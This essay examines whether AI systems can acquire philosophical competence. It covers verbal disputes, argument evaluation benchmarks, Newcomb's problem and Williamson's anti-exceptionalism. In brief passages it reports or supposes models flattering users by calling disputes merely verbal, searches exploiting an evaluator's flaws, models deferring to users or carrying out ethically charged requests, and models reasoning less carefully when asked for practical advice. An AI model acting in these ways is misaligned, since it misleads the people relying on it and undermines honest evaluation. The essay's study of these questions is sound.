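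One of them might insist that they still disagree about which property is *really* justification. Chalmers replies that this is only a question about usage. If someone offered a prize for knowing whether the man really went round the squirrel, the judges could settle it by studying how people use "go round", without learning anything more about the squirrel. They couldn't find out where a particle is by studying how people use words.

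Chalmers admits that the method isn't mechanical. The second step requires people to recognise a real disagreement, which is part of what they wanted help with. But they can judge unclear cases by comparing them with clear ones, such as the jurors' disagreement about a stabbing.

### Bedrock

Sometimes people can't restate their disagreement even though it is real. Suppose two people disagree about whether it is right for a surgeon to kill one patient to save five others. If they stop using the word "right", they still disagree about whether he ought to do it. If they also stop using "ought", "should", "wrong" and every other moral word, they can't say what they disagree about, because they agree about who would live, who would die and what everyone would feel. But it would be odd to conclude that they never disagreed about the surgeon.

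Chalmers says that when people in a dispute run out of vocabulary for clarifying it, they have reached a bedrock concept, one so basic that nobody can clarify disputes about it in more basic terms. His candidates include consciousness, existence and some concepts of space and time. A bedrock concept needn't stand for anything physically basic. Conversely, even if spin is a fundamental property, he thinks the concept of spin isn't bedrock, because people can restate a dispute about a particle's spin as one about the role that spin plays in physics.

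If there are bedrock concepts, failing to find a remaining disagreement doesn't prove that a dispute was verbal. Hirsch's principle of charity also becomes less reliable. If one community says flies are conscious and another says only humans are, a charitable interpreter would tend to think they mean different things by "conscious". But if the concept is bedrock, they may mean the same thing and one of them may be badly wrong.

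Chalmers thinks the method would leave philosophers with disputes involving bedrock concepts and disputes about which concepts are bedrock. Both kinds are as hard as any in philosophy. For most other terms, he expects to find several useful concepts, and little to depend on which one gets the traditional name. If he is right, there is no deep question about which of the two properties is justification.

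But anyone who is losing an argument can claim that their word expresses a bedrock concept, and Chalmers has no foolproof way to check. He points out that the claim is implausible for most words. If two people agree about everything except whether something is a car, they are surely just arguing about the word "car". A critic may also deny that any concepts are more basic than others, and see only a web of related words. Chalmers has no conclusive argument against this view. The critic could still use the method, but would have to stop whenever a new formulation no longer made the dispute clearer.

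### Does a language model understand what it says?

Millière and Buckner warn that researchers use words like "understanding" in different ways and so risk talking past one another. Suppose a model writes, "The kettle is hot, so don't touch it." Mia says that it understands the sentence, and Tom says that it doesn't. Ban "understand", "grasp" and "know what it means", and introduce three new terms:

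- A system understands₁ a sentence if it can use it correctly and draw the right conclusions from it, including in new situations.
- A system understands₂ a sentence if its words refer to things in the world, such as kettles.
- A system understands₃ a sentence if it consciously experiences grasping it.

If Mia means the first and Tom means the third, they may agree that the model has the ability and that it isn't conscious, which would end their dispute. Other pairs of people will find that they still disagree.

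Tom and Mia may disagree about what the model can do. If Tom thinks it has only memorised similar sentences, he should expect it to fail on unfamiliar ones, and they can design a test of this without using the word "understanding".

Disputes about reference are harder to classify. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, because nothing in its training connects words to the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen replied that a model's words might inherit their reference from human writers, drawing on Saul Kripke's account of names. On that account, someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman" can use it to refer to the physicist, because a chain of speakers connects her use of it to him. Millière and Buckner explain that Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name for the same person as the speaker she got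 it from. They add that philosophers disagree about whether models have such intentions or need them.

Mia and Tom can now describe the model without using the word "refer". They may agree that people who had seen kettles wrote the training text, that the model has never touched one, and that it has no intentions. If they do, but Tom still says that the model's words don't refer to kettles, they probably just disagree about whether "refer" requires an intention. If they instead disagree about whether the model has intentions, they can apply the same method to "intention".

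Mia and Tom may also agree about everything the model does, both internally and in its behavior, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. Chalmers would say they have reached bedrock. Daniel Dennett argued that once people have settled what a system can do, such as tell things apart and report on its own states, any further question about its consciousness is empty. On his view, Mia and Tom have nothing left to disagree about. So they can use the method to separate the parts of their dispute they can test from the parts they can drop, but not to determine whether their remaining disagreement about consciousness is real.

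### Free will

Compatibilists think that people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Suppose a compatibilist defines freedom as the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and an incompatibilist defines it as the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂). They can agree that determinism is compatible with freedom₁ but not with freedom₂. Do they still disagree about anything?

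Chalmers thinks that whether the dispute over free will is verbal depends on which philosophers are arguing. Peter Strawson and his son Galen may really disagree about whether people could be morally responsible if determinism were true. J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom, however, might both accept that determinism leaves room for a modest kind of responsibility but not for the kind that would justify punishing people because they deserve to suffer. In that case they disagree only about whether "free will" requires the stronger kind.

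Others, including Peter van Inwagen, care more about whether people could have done otherwise. Suppose Leo steals a bicycle and determinism is true. Both sides can accept that he would have left the bicycle alone if he had wanted to, and that the past and the laws of nature together guaranteed the theft. A compatibilist may then say that "could" has two senses and that the only remaining question is which sense matters for blame. But van Inwagen could reply that Leo either could have left the bicycle alone or couldn't, and that distinguishing two senses changes the question. If what a person could have done is a bedrock concept, he may be right. Chalmers suggests that some philosophers might even treat "free" itself as bedrock.

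The result is again contested because people who apply the method first have to decide where it stops, and the two sides are likely to choose different stopping points. The method can still help some of them, because two people who agree about what Leo deserves and what the court should do to him probably don't need to agree about the words "free will".

### Arguing about how to use a word

In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) describes the common view that people should declare a dispute over once it turns out to be merely verbal. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argued in 2013 that this can be a mistake, because people often use a word to argue about how everyone should use it. Plunkett and Sundell call this metalinguistic negotiation. In one of their examples, sports fans who know how fast the champion racehorse Secretariat ran disagree about whether he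 was an athlete. Calling someone an athlete is a way of honouring them, and the fans disagree about whether a horse should receive that honour.

Chalmers accepts that there are real questions about what words ought to mean, and he thinks the astronomers' argument about Pluto is best understood as a dispute over one of them. He could add that the fans arguing about Secretariat would argue better if they asked directly whether a list of great athletes should include horses. This approach works less well for torture. Laws and treaties forbid torture by name, so two officials who agree about exactly what an interrogator did may still have to argue about whether it was torture, and the interrogator's freedom may depend on the result. Someone who followed the method too literally would dismiss their dispute, because the method ignores disagreements that matter only because of how the banned word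 is used. People therefore also need to ask whether anything depends on what the word covers.

Plunkett and Sundell's idea can also be applied too broadly. The people watching the squirrel could claim that they were negotiating the use of "go round" all along. A reasonable test is whether people in a dispute can say what would go better if everyone used the disputed term their way. The fans and the officials can, but the people watching the squirrel probably can't.

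### Facts that look like words

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a factual disagreement because it looks verbal. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael says that the whale is a fish, even though he knows it has lungs and warm blood. Chalmers uses him as an example of someone who might disagree with a biologist only about the word "fish". But another person might call a whale a fish because she thinks it has gills. She would take it back if she saw a dissection, and Hirsch thinks that kind of evidence can show that a dispute isn't verbal. Both people say the same thing, so a listener has to find out what would change each speaker's mind.

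Even an explicit argument about a definition can be about facts. Suppose two doctors disagree about whether to define death as the permanent loss of all brain function. One objects because she thinks patients in this state sometimes recover. She needs evidence about those patients more than a distinction between two senses of "death".

People can also seem to agree when they don't. Two managers may both say their company's chatbot should be honest, although one means it should never say anything false and the other means it should never mislead anyone. They may not discover the difference until the chatbot misleads a customer with a true statement.

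### Do tables exist?

Hirsch developed his test mainly for arguments about which physical objects exist. Some philosophers say that only particles exist, so there are no tables. Others say that any two objects make up a third, including one made of Michael Bloomberg's nose and the Chrysler Building. Hirsch thinks these disputes are verbal, and that ordinary English speakers, who believe in tables but not in an object made of the nose and the building, are right in plain English.

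In *Quantifier Variance*, Hirsch and Warren use two imaginary languages to explain how a dispute can be verbal. In one, "There is a table" is true whenever particles are arranged in the shape of a table, while in the other it is false even then. Speakers of both languages can describe every arrangement of particles, so each side can speak the truth in its own language.

The philosopher Theodore Sider objects that one of two true descriptions may match the structure of reality better. A chemist who sorts samples by element has better categories than one who sorts them by the day of the week they arrived, even if both keep perfect records. In *Hirsch's Attack on Ontologese* (2014), Sider says that "there is" may also have one meaning that fits the world's structure. If it does, philosophers could agree to use the phrase with that meaning, in a language he calls Ontologese, and then have a real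 argument about whether tables exist.

Hirsch had replied that nobody can speak a language just by intending to. Someone who moves to Israel and announces that he will speak the world's oldest language is still speaking Hebrew. Sider answers that Ontologese differs from English only in what "there is" means, and that scientists make similar changes. Physicists arguing about relativity, for instance, can agree to ignore part of the ordinary meaning of "simultaneous".

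Hirsch and Warren have a stronger reply. Suppose that for every sentence in one language, there is a sentence in the other that is true in exactly the same possible circumstances. People can then use either language to describe every state of the world, and it is hard to see how one could be closer to the truth. But according to Sider, Hirsch accepts that some categories, such as the chemist's, fit the world better than others. Hirsch therefore needs to explain why "there is" should be different. Sider assumes in his reply that the world has this kind of structure, and concedes that a view like Hirsch's might well be right if it doesn't. As he intends, his reply gives people who already believe in such structure a way to resist Hirsch's argument, but it gives others little reason to believe in it.

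Chalmers's method doesn't settle the matter either. If existence is a bedrock concept, the two sides may really disagree about tables even though they can't restate their disagreement in other terms, and interpreting them charitably can't show that both are right.

### Could a language model run the method?

A model that helped people with such disputes would need to spot ambiguous words, keep track of what each person believes, and ask when their words don't make this clear. It would then need to find a sentence on which they still disagree and check that settling it would help settle the original argument. It would also need to recognize when a disagreement is not just about words. Telling two people who disagree about the surgeon that they merely mean different things by "right" would be as unhelpful as letting the argument about the squirrel continue.

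Diagnosing a dispute as verbal, like dissolving a question, is easy to fake. Training on people's ratings could teach a model to say "You're both right, you just mean different things" too often, because it offends nobody. A good diagnosis is more specific. Vermeulen's account in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, for example, is meant to identify which substantive issues remain after people clear up the confusion.

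AbstentionBench and BullshitBench don't test this skill, or philosophical disputes in general, because they present a model with questions rather than with two people who disagree. A tester could write pairs of short dialogues in which people argue over the same sentence, but change what the speakers believe from one dialogue to the other. In one, they would agree about how the man and the squirrel moved, so their dispute would be verbal. In the other, one of them would think that the animal was a mouse, so they would disagree about a fact. The tester would know the right answers because they made up the beliefs, and a model that called every dispute verbal would get half of them wrong.

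Philosophical disputes would be harder to grade. A follower of Dennett and a follower of Chalmers would mark the same answer about machine consciousness differently. They could still agree to give credit for an explanation of which concepts the model treats as bedrock and how its diagnosis would change if it treated other concepts that way.

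## The skills that make up philosophical competence

Noticing that two people use a word differently is one of many skills philosophers need. Developers can test a single skill more easily than philosophical competence as a whole, so a list of such skills would help them. But a system with every skill on the list might still not be a good philosopher.

### Wei Dai's three parts

Wei Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* divides philosophical work into three parts, which make a short list of the skills involved: proposing arguments, evaluating them and changing mentally as a result. He describes the last part as updating a hidden state, meaning whatever in a philosopher's mind determines how she will propose and evaluate arguments next time.

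For example, in 1900 many logicians assumed that every description picks out a set. Bertrand Russell then considered the set of all sets that don't contain themselves. If this set contains itself, it doesn't, and if it doesn't, it does. Logicians who understood the paradox started looking for similar constructions in other systems and rejected assumptions they would once have accepted. Their later papers show only the results of this change.

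Evaluation looks like the easiest part for a model to learn, since original proposals are rare and nobody can observe the hidden state. Philosophers have published many evaluations of arguments, including hundreds of replies to Gettier's three-page paper. Wei Dai finds it "tempting" to think that a model could learn to evaluate arguments fairly easily, and that a computer could then search for the arguments the model rates highest.

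He doesn't trust this plan, partly because a search can exploit the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose one argument in 100,000 contains a trick that makes the model give it top marks. A search through ten arguments has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding such a trick, but a search through a million will almost certainly find one. The plan also leaves out the hidden state, so the evaluator never changes. A model that had learned to evaluate from logicians in 1900 would have kept approving the assumption that Russell refuted.

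### Have models learned to evaluate arguments?

Researchers can now test part of this with three benchmarks of "conceptual reasoning", which a post on Anthropic's alignment blog defines as reasoning about questions that have no practically verifiable answer, so that people have to rely heavily on argument. One of the benchmarks, LMCA, tests how well a model evaluates arguments. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it contains 560 positions and 1,461 arguments against them, with 2,140 expert ratings. The model rates the arguments too, and its score is the correlation between its ratings and the experts'.

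The forum post *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)* explains that judging an argument in its context is easier than judging the final conclusion. For instance, people who disagree about whether eating meat is wrong can agree that "it's wrong because it's unnatural" is a poor argument, since wearing glasses is unnatural too. But the dataset has about 1.5 ratings per argument, so it is hard to tell how often a model's disagreement with an expert is a mistake.

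*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning made a model better at evaluating critiques. The improvement remained when the researchers rewrote the critiques, so the model hadn't just learned to recognise a style. But most of the gain came from spotting low-quality critiques, many of them written by models. This supports the idea that models can learn some evaluation skills from examples, but it is weaker evidence that they can recognise an unusual argument that is better than it looks, as readers of Gettier had to in 1963.

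Generating many proposals has turned out to be easier than you would expect from Wei Dai's argument. Drucker and Mahowald's models produced plenty of counterexamples, though experts rejected many of them. A better evaluator would help filter out the bad ones, but it couldn't select a new kind of argument that no model had proposed.

### Six skills and tasks that reveal them

Wei Dai's parts of philosophical competence are too broad to test one by one, so the table divides them into narrower skills and gives an invented task for each.

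| Skill | Task |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing an argument | Supply the missing premise in "You can't blame the dog, because he doesn't know any better." |
| Finding a counterexample | Refute "To promise is to say that you will do something." |
| Drawing a distinction | Find the mistake in "Whatever will be will be, so seat belts are pointless." |
| Noticing one's own confusion | Solve a puzzle whose obvious answer contradicts something you said earlier, and report the conflict before anyone points it out. |
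| Holding calibrated confidence | Give probabilities for many claims, so that about 70% of those you call 70% likely are true. |
| Choosing problems | Pick which of ten open questions deserves a year's work, and defend the choice. |

The missing premise in the argument about the dog is that nobody deserves blame for something they didn't know was wrong. "Nobody can blame a dog for anything" would also make the argument valid, but it leaves out the speaker's reason. Kierans and colleagues test this skill with arguments from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's articles on three major moral theories. These arguments are well known, so a model may reproduce them from training data instead of reconstructing them.

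A passenger who says "I'm going to be sick" is a counterexample to the definition of promising. The seat belt argument confuses two claims. "Necessarily, if you will survive the drive, you will survive it" is trivially true. "If you will survive the drive, you will necessarily survive it" would make seat belts pointless, but nothing in the argument supports it.

Noticing confusion is harder to define. Wei Dai observes that people who meet an unfamiliar case sometimes feel confused instead of confidently applying what they already know. A commenter on his essay suggests that confusion is what a reasoner feels when new evidence makes her beliefs more spread out. Suppose a coin has landed heads 1,000 times. She is 99% sure that it has two heads and divides the other 1% equally among four other explanations. Then it lands tails, which rules out two heads. If the four remaining explanations predicted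 this equally well, each now has a probability of 25%. The entropy of her beliefs, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possibilities, measures their spread and rises from 0.10 to 2 bits.

This works for the coin, but philosophers often become confused without new evidence, when they realise that two of their beliefs conflict. The right explanation may also be one that nobody has thought of yet. A model could assign sensible probabilities to all the known answers to a question and still miss both a conflict among its beliefs and the possibility that the right answer is not yet known.

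A tester can sometimes show that a group of philosophers is overconfident, even though nobody knows which of their answers are true. If 100 philosophers split evenly between two incompatible answers, and each is 95% sure, at least 50 of them are wrong, whereas only about five would be if they were well calibrated. A tester can also check a model's predictions on questions people can settle, such as whether experts will accept its counterexample. Carlsmith points out that philosophy draws on skills people use elsewhere, including the calibration of good forecasters, so developers can train some of these skills on questions with known answers.

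### Hájek's heuristics

Alan Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, has collected hundreds of techniques for doing philosophy. He says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he started the list as a graduate student, when he noticed people asking the same kind of good question at talk after talk. He compares his heuristics to the advice in chess books, such as castling early. They break a hard problem into easier ones, and he thinks they can also help people find faults in their own papers before others do.

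One heuristic is to check extreme cases. To test the claim that every event has a cause, for example, it is easier to start with the first event than to search all of history for an exception. Hájek offers the Big Bang as a counterexample, though someone who thinks the Big Bang had a cause, or wasn't the first event, won't accept it.

The heuristic also applies to the principle that an outcome is better if it contains more total happiness. The extreme cases combine the smallest benefits with the largest number of people. Suppose that a trillion trillion people would each enjoy one slightly more pleasant second if one person suffered agony for fifty years. With enough people, the principle implies that the outcome with the agony is better. Many philosophers consider this a counterexample, while others accept the conclusion. The heuristic helps people find the hardest cases for the principle,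 but they still have to decide whether those cases refute it.

Another of Hájek's heuristics is to look out for the word "the", because "the X" usually presupposes exactly one X, and there may be several or none. People tell each other to do the right thing, for example, but several actions may be equally good, and in a terrible dilemma there may be no right one. Similarly, "choose the option with the highest expected value" gives no answer if someone offers you as many happy days as the number you write down, because you could always write a larger one.

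This heuristic also applies to Carlsmith's idea of human-like philosophy if we describe it as *the* philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, since there may be several such philosophies or none. Carlsmith recognises that there may be several and leaves open whose philosophy an AI system should follow.

Giving a model Hájek's list would be easy. The model could then take any claim, push each thing that varies, such as size, number or time, to its limit, and describe the resulting case. Judging whether the case is a real counterexample is much harder. Some heuristics also mislead people who apply them without thinking. For example, Hájek mentions that philosophers often argue that something is possible because they can conceive of it. But it seems conceivable both that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes and that some huge even number isn't. Only one of these is possible,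 because mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise.

Hájek warns against following the heuristics mindlessly. Chess programs have learned when to ignore the usual advice, but they could practise by playing millions of games and seeing who won. A fair test of whether teaching a model the list helps would compare that model with the same model without the list, giving both equal time to think. The test would count how many of each one's counterexamples to new definitions experts accept.

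### Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is convenient for measuring individual skills because it has both questions with clear answers and questions that divide experts. Its most famous puzzle is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. Robert Nozick first published it in 1969, according to *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026).

A transparent box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the closed box or take both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. What should you do?

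Let *p* be the probability that the predictor is right about you, whichever choice you make. The average winnings are then

One box = 1,000,000 × *p*

Both boxes = 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) + 1,000

If *p* is 0.99, taking one box gets you $990,000 on average, and taking both gets you $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average whenever *p* is above 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. On the other hand, the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more.

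Evidential decision theory recommends taking one box, because it treats a person's choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because it considers only what the choice can cause. Philosophers lean towards taking both. Among 100 philosophers of language, for example, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports 47% for two boxes and 25% for one.

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released a dataset of questions about decision problems like Newcomb's. According to Epoch AI, the version now called DTBench has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them written by Oesterheld. Of these, 407 have a correct answer that both sides of the debate should accept, such as what a given theory recommends in a new situation, and a second expert checked each one. Guessing scores 40%, so a model that scores 70% is halfway between guessing and a perfect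 score. The other 130 questions ask for the model's own view and don't count towards the score.

Oesterheld and colleagues found that models that were better at these questions also tended to favour evidential decision theory. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal check in which all the major models chose one box.

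The same post suggests that models may have picked up their preference for one box from online forums whose members favour it. The correlation would look much the same whether the more capable models prefer one box because they reason better and see that it is right, or just because they learned more from those forums.

The questions about attitudes can also measure the wrong thing. Emery Cooper, who helped develop the benchmark, looked at the questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer and found that sixteen of them also tested something else. In one, an assistant notices that a program will make an AI agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends, and the model has to say whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no every time, which counts as the causal answer, though someone who favours evidential theory could easily say the same.

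### Choosing a problem

Newcomb's problem can look like a waste of time, since nobody meets a predictor like the one it describes. Daniel Dennett worried about this kind of waste in a 2006 essay on "chmess", a game he invented that is like chess except that the king can move two squares. There are as many truths about chmess as about chess, and proving them would take as much skill, but hardly anyone has a reason to care. Dennett thought some philosophical debates were like this. He suggested checking whether anyone outside the profession can be brought to care about the answer, and whether bright students see the point.

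A tester could give a model pairs of questions, one about a real puzzle and one about a puzzle made by changing a rule at random, and see whether it identifies the second as not worth a year's work. Real choices are harder, because people can't always tell in advance which problems will matter. Newcomb's problem, for example, might well have failed Dennett's test in 1969. Kundu and colleagues write that evidential reasoning has often been regarded as a philosophical curiosity. It now has a practical use, because two AI agents that run on the same model may make the same choice for the same reasons, so each agent's choice is evidence about the other's.

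The philosophers Ye and colleagues interviewed in 2024 said their ideas usually came from noticing something in the world that bothered them, often in a conversation or while reading. Some started from a conclusion that seemed morally wrong, and others from a scientific result that needed explaining. A model that only answers people's questions never has to choose a problem itself.

### Too neutral and too passive?

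In interviews lasting 30 to 60 minutes each, philosophers from 14 American departments discussed language models, and those with little experience of the models tried GPT-4 during the conversation. Some thought the models could at least help with teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic. But philosophers also called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly" because they commented on ideas without committing themselves. The philosophers also found the models servile and incurious, which is a problem for someone who doesn't yet know what she wants to ask. A good colleague listens charitably but is also willing to push an idea further.

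The complaint about neutrality is now only partly true. Current models take sides on Newcomb's problem, and Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (2026) mentions several academic philosophers who use AI in their research. But The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports that on a benchmark called Philosophy Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5 models largely avoided moral language, relied heavily on what the user wanted and showed little independent ethical reflection. Grok 4.2 also showed little reflection, and it carried out ethically charged requests that other models refused. These models might still disappoint a philosopher who wanted a partner with views of its own.

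There is less reason to think the complaint about passivity is out of date. Most tests give a model a question and grade the answer, so they can't measure whether the model would have raised a better question itself.

### Do the parts add up?

A system can be good at each skill and still often fail at work that needs all of them. If a piece of work needs all six skills in the table, and each succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, the work succeeds only 53% of the time. The real rate may be higher, because one skill can correct another's mistakes, as when someone notices her confusion and revisits a bad distinction. But a system can also fail even when every skill works perfectly.

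Suppose Omar is trying to define trust, which is a problem worth working on. He first proposes that trusting someone means expecting her to keep her promises. An AI system restates his idea accurately and replies that parents trust a babysitter to call an ambulance even if she never promised to. He revises the definition, and the system finds another counterexample. It also distinguishes trusting a person from relying on a clock, admits when it is confused, and gives well-calibrated estimates of how likely each new definition is to be false. After fifty rounds, Omar gives up without a definition. A better partner might have let a flawed definition stand for a while to see whether it explained anything, such as why betrayal hurts more than bad luck.

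Scientists face the same choice. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and looked for another planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they again looked for a planet, but there wasn't one, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit with a new theory. The rule "keep a good theory despite a counterexample" would have worked for Uranus but failed for Mercury.

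Some philosophers conclude that judgement about when to use each skill is the most important skill. Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that rules can't replace judgement, because people need judgement to apply any rule, including a rule for applying other rules. He thought that a doctor could know many excellent rules and still fail to see that one of them applies to a particular patient. He also thought that people develop judgement through practice rather than instruction.

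Kant's argument suggests that adding more heuristics to the list won't be enough. It doesn't show that a machine can't have judgement, since a trained model needn't work by consulting explicit rules either. A critic could reply that "judgement" is just a name for whatever we haven't yet described. To answer this, people who defend the concept need a way to test judgement separately, for instance by showing that a model has a skill and then seeing whether it uses the skill when the task doesn't name it.

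*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) comes close to such a test. In 480 trials, four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, considered the same statistical relationship either as academic critics or as practical advisers. If companies with more staff training earn more, for instance, a careful reader would consider that this may be because richer companies can afford more training. The models were much less cautious about inferring causes when the user wanted practical recommendations, which is also when a mistake would harm the user most.

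Kundu and colleagues found something similar with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a relative of Newcomb's problem. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does. But suppose you think that, with probability *s*, the other player will choose as you do, and that otherwise she will defect. Then cooperating gets you 2*s* points on average and defecting gets you 1, so evidential reasoning favours cooperating when *s* is above one half.

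The researchers told nine models how similar the other player was to them, as a percentage. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and many of them explained their choice with reasoning of this kind. In a later experiment with five models, the similarity score supposedly came from coin tosses or die rolls, which can't predict how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that these scores were noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. The random scores influenced Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. These models could follow the argument from similarity to cooperation, but they didn't check whether the score measured similarity.

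## Whether philosophical skill is ordinary reasoning

A model that relies on a similarity score after learning that it came from a coin toss may just be reasoning carelessly. If so, developers could make it better at philosophy by training it in science and mathematics, where they can check its work and so reward careful reasoning. But if philosophy requires a separate ability, a system could prove new theorems and design new drugs and still be bad at philosophy.

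The question is whether a system that is excellent at science and mathematics would be good at philosophy without further training. This is easy to confuse with whether developers could build a system that is good at philosophy at all. Someone who speaks excellent French could probably learn Finnish, but knowing French doesn't mean she already speaks it.

Exceptionalism about philosophy is the view that philosophy differs in kind from other inquiry, either in its methods or in the ability it requires. Anti-exceptionalists deny this. Chen (2022), in *Philosophy as a Cognitive Enterprise*, traces anti-exceptionalism to Quine, who called science "self-conscious common sense" and thought philosophy had essentially the same purpose and method as science. The best-known anti-exceptionalist today is Timothy Williamson.

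### Williamson's case

In *Is Philosophy a Science?*, a lecture for the Royal Institute of Philosophy's centenary in 2025–26, Williamson distinguishes a narrow sense of "science", natural science with its experiments and measuring instruments, from a broad sense, any systematic, critical inquiry based on evidence. A subject can be rigorous without being a natural science, though critics often argue as if it couldn't. Mathematicians rarely do experiments, and historians work from archives. Williamson once told a hard-line opponent that anyone who wants to know what happened at the Battle of Gettysburg should ask a historian rather than a physicist. The man replied that history isn't really a source of knowledge, but he didn't know what to say about mathematics.

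According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a forum post from April 2026, Williamson usually takes an alleged difference between philosophy and the sciences and argues that it misdescribes one of them or doesn't amount to much. For example, he disputes the claim that scientists rely on observation and philosophers don't. He thinks a person's evidence is everything she knows, however she learned it. He adds that scientists don't simply write down what they see. Researchers studying chimpanzees, for instance, may have three graduate students describe the same video independently and keep only what all three agree on.

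Williamson (2007), in *Philosophical Knowledge and Knowledge of Counterfactuals*, argues that it would be surprising if evolution had given people a special faculty for philosophy, since being good at philosophy didn't help anyone survive in the Stone Age. He says that positing such a faculty "looks like a scam". He expects philosophers to use general abilities sharpened by practice, just as mathematicians built their subject on the ability to count and reason.

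### What would have happened

Thought experiments are a challenge to this view, since people outside philosophy rarely settle questions by describing imaginary job applicants. Williamson replies that thought experiments use the everyday ability to judge what would happen if something were so. In his example, a hiker sees a rock slide down a mountain into a bush and wonders where it would have gone without the bush. She imagines the rock bouncing on down the slope and concludes that it would have ended up in the lake. She could have imagined it flying into the air, but her sense of how rocks behave keeps her imagination realistic.

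Philosophers call such claims about what would have happened counterfactuals. Williamson points out that people need them to learn from their mistakes, because they have to work out which action would have turned out better. In *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking* (2005), he argues that readers of Gettier use the same ability. His version of Gettier's argument goes roughly like this:

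1. Someone could be in Smith's situation.
2. If someone were in Smith's situation, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

Claims about what must be true work similarly. To find out whether something could have been otherwise, people can suppose that it was and see whether they reach a contradiction. For example, supposing that twelve people came to a party but no more than eleven did leads immediately to a contradiction. Vetter's *Williamsonian Modal Epistemology* describes the resulting view, on which knowledge of what is possible is continuous with everyday knowledge of the world.

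Ichikawa (2009) objects in *Knowing the intuition and knowing the counterfactual* that counterfactuals like the second premise are too easily false and too hard to know. For example, Gettier doesn't say whether a reliable friend has told Smith that the company hires only people with ten coins in their pockets. Suppose a friend would have told him this if the story had come true. Then Smith would have had knowledge and the premise is false, but Gettier still seems to have refuted the analysis. Williamson can reply that Gettier would only need to add a sentence to the story.

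The comparison with the rock has a more serious weakness. The hiker could test her judgement by removing the bush and rolling similar rocks, but nobody can test the verdict on Smith that way. Readers can easily imagine what happens to Smith and his coins, and any disagreement is about whether to call the result knowledge. Williamson could reply that people constantly judge who knows what and sometimes discover they were wrong, as when a colleague they thought knew about a meeting doesn't turn up. But people mostly get this feedback on ordinary cases, not on unusual ones like Gettier's.

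Williamson's argument is also about people. Any human scientist can judge where a rock would roll, because everyday life requires that sort of ability, but a machine might prove theorems without it.

### From anti-exceptionalism to automation

The April post argues that, if Williamson is right, developers who can build AI systems to automate the natural and formal sciences can also build them to automate philosophy. It gives two reasons. First, the methods overlap, so a system that can use the methods of science should be able to use those of philosophy. Second, if philosophers progress through many small contributions rather than a few visionary leaps, many copies of an AI system could work on small problems at the same time. The post's author nevertheless thinks, without much confidence, that Williamson is probably wrong and that Wei Dai, who sees philosophy as unlike science, is probably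 right.

Even if Williamson is right, this conclusion is only about what developers could build. He holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from each other, but they differ a lot. A brilliant topologist isn't necessarily a good historian, and a system that proves theorems may be unable to tell whether a general's memoirs are honest. So one could accept Williamson's view and still expect a system that is superb at mathematics to be mediocre at philosophy.

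Williamson's advice that philosophers build more models shows where an AI system might struggle. Epistemologists often study uncertainty by imagining a lottery in which everyone knows exactly how many tickets were sold, which real buyers don't know. Williamson says that learning from a model takes precise knowledge of its mathematics and rough knowledge of how it resembles the real thing. A system that is excellent at mathematics could calculate anything about the lottery, but it might still misjudge whether a juror's doubts about a defendant are enough like a ticket-holder's doubts about winning for the model to apply.

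### Rational insight

Some exceptionalists think that philosophers rely on rational insight, a source of knowledge separate from observation. Laurence BonJour defends this view in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). He argues that someone who understands a claim can sometimes simply see that it has to be true.

BonJour argues that nobody can do without such insight. Suppose a doctor sees a rash and concludes that a child has measles. She needs a principle that connects rashes to measles. She can support it with observations of earlier patients, but however many she has observed, she needs another principle to get from those patients to this one. So either people have a source of justification other than observation, or they aren't justified in believing anything beyond what they have observed.

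George Bealer, who thinks of intuitions as intellectual seemings, argues that philosophers can in principle answer most of their central questions without relying on the sciences, because the answers don't depend on the facts that scientists discover. If he is right, a system could know all of physics and biology and still have most of philosophy left to do.

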